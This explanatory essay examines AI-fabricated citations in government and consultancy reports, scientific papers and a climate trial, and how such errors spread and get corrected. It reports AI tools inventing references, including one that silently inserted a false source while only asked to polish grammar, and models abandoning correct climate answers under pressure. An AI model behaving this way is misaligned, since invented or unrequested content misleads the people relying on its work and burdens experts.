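In May 2025, a US government commission published its "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health. The report put overprescription in mild cases of asthma at 25% to 40%, citing a paper called "Overprescribing of oral corticosteroids for children with asthma". The lung specialist named as the paper's first author told reporters he hadn't written it, according to NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist*. When the reporters searched Google for the exact title, the only result was the government's report.

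Google had indexed the invented paper's title within a week. A hurried checker who saw the title in a government document might have concluded that the paper existed.

### Five official documents

Outsiders found invented or faulty references in at least five prominent official documents between May 2025 and April 2026.

| Document | Faulty references | Who found them | How long they stood | What happened next |
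|---|---|---|---|---|
| US children's health report | 7 of 522 | Reporters at NOTUS | 7 days | The government replaced them and reworded some claims |
| Deloitte's welfare report for Australia | At least 4 | Chris Rudge, a legal researcher | About 3 months | Deloitte corrected the report and repaid part of its fee |
| Deloitte's health staffing plan for Newfoundland and Labrador | At least 4 | Reporters at The Independent | At least 6 months | Deloitte corrected the plan, and the province changed its rules for contractors |
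| South Africa's draft AI policy | At least 6 of 67 | The civil rights group Article One and the news site News24 | 16 days | The minister withdrew the draft |
| A threat report by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA | 26 of 492 | Researchers at Westfälische Hochschule in Germany | About 2 months until the first correction | The agency edited the references |

All five documents had readers with a reason to check them closely. A drainage plan for a small town has few such readers, and errors in one may go unnoticed, so the known cases are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

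AI also may not have caused every error. The US government blamed "formatting issues". Tuquero (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, notes that some of the report's links contained "oaicite", a marker that ChatGPT users have seen in its output. This is good evidence that somebody used ChatGPT, but not that ChatGPT produced all seven references.

Deloitte used generative AI in a report for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations on the computer system that applies penalties to people on welfare. According to Newsday (2025), Rudge, who works at Sydney University, alerted the media to errors in the report. Letters released by the department show that a journalist sent it a list of faulty references on 22 August 2025. The list included two works that their supposed author, Lisa Burton Crawford, confirmed did not exist. On 2 September, Deloitte told the Department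 of Finance that it had used AI to format citations and summarise a court case, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations complained that Deloitte had never told it about the use of AI, and demanded the final instalment of the fee back.

In September 2025, Radio-Canada reported false citations in a major Newfoundland and Labrador report on education, according to CTV News' *N.L. government pledges strict review on AI use*. Two months later, The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* identified at least four false citations in the province's 526-page healthcare staffing plan, which had cost nearly C$1.6 million. According to *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025), Deloitte Canada replied that it had not used AI to write the plan,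 only to support "a small number of research citations".

A resident complained to the province's accounting watchdog. In May 2026 the watchdog found it had no jurisdiction because the province had hired Deloitte's consulting company, not its registered accounting firm, according to Ricochet's *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report*. A government that wants someone to answer for errors in a consultant's report should therefore write that into the contract. The province now requires bidders to disclose every intended use of AI.

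South Africa's government withdrew its draft AI policy instead of correcting it. According to Moonstone's *Draft AI policy scrapped after fake citation findings*, the government published the draft on 10 April 2026, Article One wrote to the minister on 24 April, and the minister withdrew the draft on 26 April. Before the withdrawal, editors of several journals had confirmed that they never published the cited articles. In a statement reproduced in Fasken's *The hallucinatory irony of it all* (2026), the minister promised consequences for the people responsible for drafting and quality assurance. Withdrawal was easier for him than for the others because the document was only a draft for public comment.

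The German researchers became suspicious of ENISA's work when links in it didn't open, according to heise's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*. One supposed Microsoft address contained the name APT29 for a group of Russian hackers that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard. ENISA said it had used AI for "minor editorial revisions". People tend to check a text less carefully after minor revisions than after a rewrite, but a model that tidies a list of references can change any of them.

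### Whether the conclusions survived

The US government and Deloitte insisted that the errors did not affect the substance of their reports. That is plausible for some of the errors. The Newfoundland plan said that the pandemic had increased the workload of respiratory therapists, which few people would dispute, but the paper it cited doesn't seem to exist. The province also argues that the plan's main value is its forecast of staffing needs, which did not depend on the faulty citations.

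The argument fails when the invented paper was the only evidence. The same plan cited a cost-effectiveness study for its claim that bonuses to keep staff would save money. Martha MacLeod, one of the supposed authors, told The Independent that her team had never done such an analysis or had the financial data for one.

The substance of the US report did change. Tuquero found that the new version dropped the figure of 25% to 40% for asthma and referred only to "evidence of overprescription". The editors also replaced the source for a claim about drug advertising aimed at teenagers with a 2006 study that used data from 1994 to 2001, and reworded the claim to match. NOTUS later reported that the update had introduced new errors.

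Looking for a new source to fit an old sentence is a poor way to correct a report, because editors can usually find one. They should first delete the claim, then search for evidence for and against it and decide whether to restore it.

Replacing invented references also doesn't correct the misuse of real papers. A biostatistician told NOTUS that the US report had cited her review as evidence on therapy, which the review didn't cover. In Australia, the journalist's list included an article by Terry Carney. Deloitte had cited it under the wrong title and, according to the complaint, in support of a point that Carney had argued against in the article.

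### Environmental reports and a climate trial

Firm evidence of invented references in a named environmental assessment is still hard to find. *Phantom science* (Parsons, 2026) describes a government report that supported a major project and appeared to be "riddled with phantom citations". Most of the links worked but led to unrelated papers. The false references all supported the developers' position that the project would not damage the environment.

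Parsons doesn't name the report, so nobody else can check the account or find out whether the report led the government to approve the project. The account is one scientist's experience, though the real links to the wrong papers resemble one of the Newfoundland citations.

One of Canada's expert witnesses in a climate case brought by young people in Vancouver admitted that he relied on ChatGPT to help compile sources and "failed to validate one of them", according to The Energy Mix's *Expert’s Credibility Questioned After AI-Generated Sources Surface in Youth Climate Trial* (2026). Even if the rest of his evidence is sound, the other side can question whether he checked it.

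Such challenges could become common in planning too. The US Department of the Interior intends to use AI more in its decisions, with a human in the loop. In June 2026, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* reported that the laboratory and OpenAI had tested AI agents on drafting environmental reviews. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond, in *Using AI in NEPA Analysis and Permitting*, warns clients that opponents may use an agency's reliance on AI to attack a permit, and advises them to make sure the agency documents its use of AI well.

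According to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), a federal judge found that the US health department had based its teen pregnancy policy on citations that do not exist. An environmental agency that relied on invented studies of a fishery could face the same kind of legal challenge.

### Invented references in published papers

Official reports get their evidence from research papers, and some of those papers now contain invented references too. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), a feature in *Nature*, describes an analysis of more than 4,000 publications that five large publishers released in 2025. The company Grounded AI took a random sample and used software to rank the publications by how suspicious their references looked. *Nature*'s reporters then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand.

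They found that 65 contained at least one reference to a publication that did not seem to exist. Another 22 had only genuine references, and 13 remained unclear, some because they cited regional journals in other languages. If the rate of 65 in 4,000 held for the roughly 7 million scholarly publications from 2025, more than 110,000 would contain an invalid reference.

The true number could well be higher, because the reporters checked only 100 publications and the software had marked several hundred more as risky. Smaller publishers may also check less. But the software was wrong about at least 22 of its top 100, so a journal should not reject a paper only because the software marked it as risky.

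An audit of biomedical papers found a much lower rate. Bove (2026) reports in *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work* that Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues examined nearly 2.5 million papers with 97 million references. They found more than 4,000 fabricated references in almost 3,000 papers.

| Source of the count | Publications | Share with at least one invalid reference |
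|---|---|---|
| Biomedical audit | 2023 | 1 in 2,828 (0.04%) |
| Biomedical audit | 2025 | 1 in 458 (0.2%) |
| Biomedical audit | First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 (0.4%) |
| *Nature* and Grounded AI | 2025, all subjects | At least 1.6% |
| Three computer science conferences | 2024 | About 0.3% |
| The same conferences | 2025 | 2.6% |

For 2025, *Nature*'s rate is about seven times that of the biomedical audit. The two studies covered different fields and used different methods, so both figures could be right. A second conference analysis, which also counted references with reworded titles, put the share at 2% to 6%. The rise over time is better evidence than any single rate because each team used the same method for every year. None of these counts gives a separate rate for climate research.

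Topaz considers AI closely associated with the increase in fabricated references, which became steep in 2024. Not every fabricated reference comes from a model, though, and people misquoted titles long before 2022. In an experiment that Naddaf and Quill describe, researchers had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental health. Nearly 20% of the reviews' 176 references were fabricated, and 45% of the genuine ones contained errors. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones with web search should do better.

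Topaz began his audit after an AI tool he used to polish a paper silently added a false reference, which the journal noticed before publication. He is an AI researcher and knew about hallucinations, but he had asked for help with grammar and formatting, so he had little reason to expect a new source.

A 2026 paper in the *International Dental Journal* on using ChatGPT to estimate the carbon emissions of dental practices cited a nonexistent *Nature* article attributed to Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers. He found out when Google Scholar notified him of the citation. One of the paper's co-authors said that ChatGPT had helped find references and the team had independently reviewed them all, but that this one had been included by mistake during drafting.

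### From publications back into models

Google's systems indexed both the asthma title and the false citation of Cabanac, so the spread of such errors from publications to search indexes is well documented. Their citation by later authors is less well documented. Topaz notes that articles from paper mills, companies that sell fake research, have already entered systematic reviews that doctors rely on. However, those articles exist and can be read, whereas an invented title has no text and can spread only if people cite it without trying to read it.

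Parsons's account appears to include the final link. After failing to find the report's references, Parsons asked Google's AI for papers on the subject and got a reference that closely resembled one of the nonexistent ones. Parsons repeatedly asked for a real paper but got only more nonexistent references.

The model may have taken the reference from the report or generated it independently. Fabricated references usually combine parts of genuine ones, such as a real author, a likely journal and common words from real titles. Two models asked about the same subject could easily produce similar combinations.

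There is better evidence that mistakes in the scientific record can get into language models and stay there. In 2025, Aaron Snoswell and colleagues at Queensland University of Technology traced the meaningless term "vegetative electron microscopy" to papers from the 1950s, in which scanning software had joined words from neighbouring columns. When they gave language models passages from those papers to complete, GPT-3 and several later models supplied the false term, while older models did not. This error came from scanning, though, so the case doesn't show how often models learn errors that other models made.

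Models that search the web could repeat an error much sooner because they don't have to be retrained first. A chatbot asked for evidence on asthma drugs in late May 2025 might have found the government's report and repeated the invented title with a working link.

Researchers could measure whether publication makes models more likely to treat invented titles as real. They could ask models about 50 invented titles that had appeared in published documents and 50 similar ones that had not. If the models treated the published titles as real more often, publication would be the likely reason. Repeating the test after publishers had corrected the documents would show whether the corrections changed the models' answers.

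### A climate paper credited to a model

Some people publish a model's output because they agree with it. *A Critical Reassessment of the Anthropogenic CO2-Global Warming Hypothesis*, published in March 2025 in the journal *Science of Climate Change*, disputes that people are the main cause of global warming. It names Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as its lead author. The human co-authors include Willie Soon, a longstanding critic of mainstream climate science.

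Supporters promoted it on social media as the first peer-reviewed climate paper led by an AI. That April, Agence France-Presse reported that a post about it by Robert Malone, a doctor known for disputing mainstream science on Covid-19, had drawn more than a million views. Scientists told the agency that the paper relied on contested studies, and researchers in computing and ethics disputed the idea that a model's authorship made it neutral.

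They were right about neutrality, because people chose the question, gave the model its instructions and decided which output to publish. The UNESCO and UCL tests found that every model changed at least one correct climate answer under pressure, so a determined co-author could probably get most models to argue for a weak position. Naming the model as lead author adds no independent judgement to the paper and makes it harder to hold anyone responsible, since a model can't answer critics or retract its work.

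To find the paper's main weakness, experts had to examine which studies it used and which it left out. That takes far longer than checking whether references exist, which would not have exposed the weakness.

### Models that correct misinformation

Language models can also bring people's views closer to the evidence. In a 2024 article in *Scientific Reports*, Kaiping Chen and colleagues had more than 3,000 people chat with GPT-3 about climate change or the Black Lives Matter movement. The people most sceptical about climate change liked the conversation least, but afterwards their answers had moved about 6% towards the scientific consensus.

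That is a small change, measured straight after the chat. Better evidence that such effects can last comes from an experiment with GPT-4, which Thomas Costello and colleagues published in *Science* the same year. More than 2,000 people each discussed a conspiracy theory they believed. On average, their belief fell by about a fifth, and it was still lower two months later. The theories were of many kinds, so the result may not hold for climate scepticism, which is often part of a person's politics.

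Researchers set up the models in both experiments, and in the conspiracy experiment they instructed the model to argue against the belief. If someone instructed a model to argue that warming is natural, it could persuade people of that too. The findings are a good reason not to treat chatbots only as a source of error, but they don't show how ordinary chatbot use affects people's views.

Models can also help find climate misinformation, though they did this best after training on examples that experts had chosen. Science News' *Spotting climate misinformation with AI requires expertly trained models* describes a study presented in March 2025. Erik Nisbet of Northwestern University and his colleagues used about 28,900 paragraphs from 53 climate-sceptic websites and blogs, sorted into five types of claim, such as "climate solutions won't work". They trained GPT-3.5 on about 26,000 of the paragraphs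 and had it sort the rest.

| Model | Score (out of 1) |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 after training on the paragraphs | 0.84 |
| RoBERTa, a small open model with the same kind of training | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o without the training | 0.75 |
| GPT-4 without the training | 0.74 |
| Best of the other open models without the training | 0.28 |

A small model with expert examples did about as well as a large one without them, which matters for organisations with little money. But all the models tested are now old, and the comparison favoured the trained ones because they had learned from the same collection that the team tested them on. Hannah Metzler, a misinformation researcher in Vienna, is not surprised that the open models did poorly, since the team lacked the computing power to run stronger ones.

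The team also tried the trained GPT-3.5 on 914 paragraphs that unreliable websites had posted on Facebook and X. Its answers mostly matched those of two experts, but it had trouble with claims about animals and plants, probably because it had been trained on too few examples of them. An agency that used such a tool would need experts to keep adding examples as the claims changed.

The main test was also easier than a moderator's work. Every paragraph came from a sceptic website, so the models had to decide which kind of misleading claim it contained, not whether it was misleading. An agency should also test such a tool on accurate texts, because flagging honest discussion of uncertainty could itself do harm.

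### What the errors cost experts

Invented references take up the time of people who had nothing to do with them. Researchers named in the US, Australian and Canadian reports had to explain to reporters that they hadn't written the papers attributed to them, and Cabanac had to investigate a citation in a dental journal. Each new document that names them could bring more enquiries.

Editors do much more of this work. Alison Johnston, co-lead editor of the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. She now runs checks she did not need before 2025. For the ICLR machine-learning conference, software screened more than 700,000 citations and flagged 9,000 for people to check. Checking them at two minutes each would take 300 hours.

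Grounded AI finds about ten times as many problematic citations in submissions as in published papers, which suggests that publishers stop most of them before publication. But editors who spend time looking up cited titles have less time to assess a paper's argument, a task in which no software can replace them.

Checking a reference also takes much longer than inventing one. A model could produce hundreds of references in minutes. According to Gizmodo's *RFK Jr.’s ‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Fake Studies*, NOTUS's reporters spent five days checking the US report's 522 citations.

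The effect on experts' authority is harder to measure. As with the witness in Vancouver, one unchecked source can give opponents a reason to question a specialist's credibility. False citations can also harm experts who did nothing wrong, by attaching their names to claims they would reject. Farber, the lung specialist, called the asthma figures an overgeneralisation of his real research, but many readers of the original report will never see his objection.

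Nobody seems to have measured whether such cases reduce public trust in climate science. People may blame the consultants or the government instead. The fear is reasonable, but so far the evidence for it consists of individual cases and the opinions of editors, researchers and politicians.

### Notices, reissues and retractions

An organisation that finds an error in a published document can add a notice, reissue the document or withdraw it. A notice is useful if it identifies which claims changed. The Australian department's page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025) refers to "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes" and doesn't mention AI. But Deloitte's letter to the department also listed a revision to an inaccurate summary of a federal court case. A lawyer who had relied on that summary would not have known from the notice to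 check it again.

Deloitte prepared versions with every change marked and sent them to the department in an email headed "Not for distribution". Publishing them would have taken almost no effort and would have let readers judge whether the changes mattered.

ENISA reissued *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025) with a change log at the end. The log has two entries, for December 2025 and January 2026, and each is only "References edited". The cover still gives the date as October 2025, so someone who finds the report cited by that date can't tell which version the citing author read, or whether a missing footnote was ever there.

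Journals usually correct a paper if the authors can show how a false reference got in and that the rest is reliable. Otherwise, they may retract it. Cabanac reported the dental paper on the public review site PubPeer in January 2026, and the journal corrected it in March to cite his real paper, a preprint from 2021. Most papers with invented references have not been retracted. In the biomedical audit, 98.4% of them had not been when Topaz's team checked. Retracting a sound paper over one bad reference would often be excessive, so the lack of a retraction doesn't mean that the publisher ignored the problem.

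The decision should depend on how the reference was used. Mohammad Hosseini and David Resnik argue that invented references in a review amount to fabricated data if they directly support its findings. In evidence synthesis, each study is part of the data. If a review of crop yields includes an invented field trial, its result is wrong, and its authors need to redo the calculation as well as correct the reference list.

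Even a clear correction often fails to reach the people who cited the error. In a 2021 study, Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider examined more than 13,000 passages in biomedical papers that cited research after its retraction. Only 5.4% acknowledged the retraction. Retractions are more visible than quiet changes to a government website, so people may miss corrections to reports even more often. No study seems to have tracked the corrections to the five official documents.

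News coverage of Deloitte's refund to the Australian government shows how an error can spread, although nothing suggests that AI had a part in this one. An Associated Press story in Newsday gave Deloitte's fee as 440,000 Australian dollars (US$290,000) and reported that the firm would refund part of it. The Independent later wrote that Deloitte had agreed to "partially refund the government US$290,000". In 2026, Rest of World reported a refund of "$290,000 out of the $440,000", giving the whole fee in US dollars as the amount refunded, and iAfrica repeated the error.

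Deloitte in fact refunded A$97,587, about 22% of the fee. The Australian Greens had published that figure in October 2025 in *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). Readers of the later stories would think that Deloitte had repaid two-thirds. A language model asked about the case could now find both figures and might well give the one that appears more often.

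A correction is more likely to reach the people who need it if the agency sends it to them. If an agency discovers that its drought report gave a region's rainfall loss as 30% when the figure in the source was 13%, it should put both figures at the top of the report, with the date and cause of the correction, and give the new version its own number. It should then write to everyone it sent the report to, and to whoever wrote any document it can find that cites the figure. It should also add the new version to its own chatbot and ask a test question to confirm that the chatbot no longer gives the old figure.

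A month later, someone should search for the old figure and the region's name. If a council's water plan still contains the figure, phoning the council will probably do more good than posting another notice on the agency's website.
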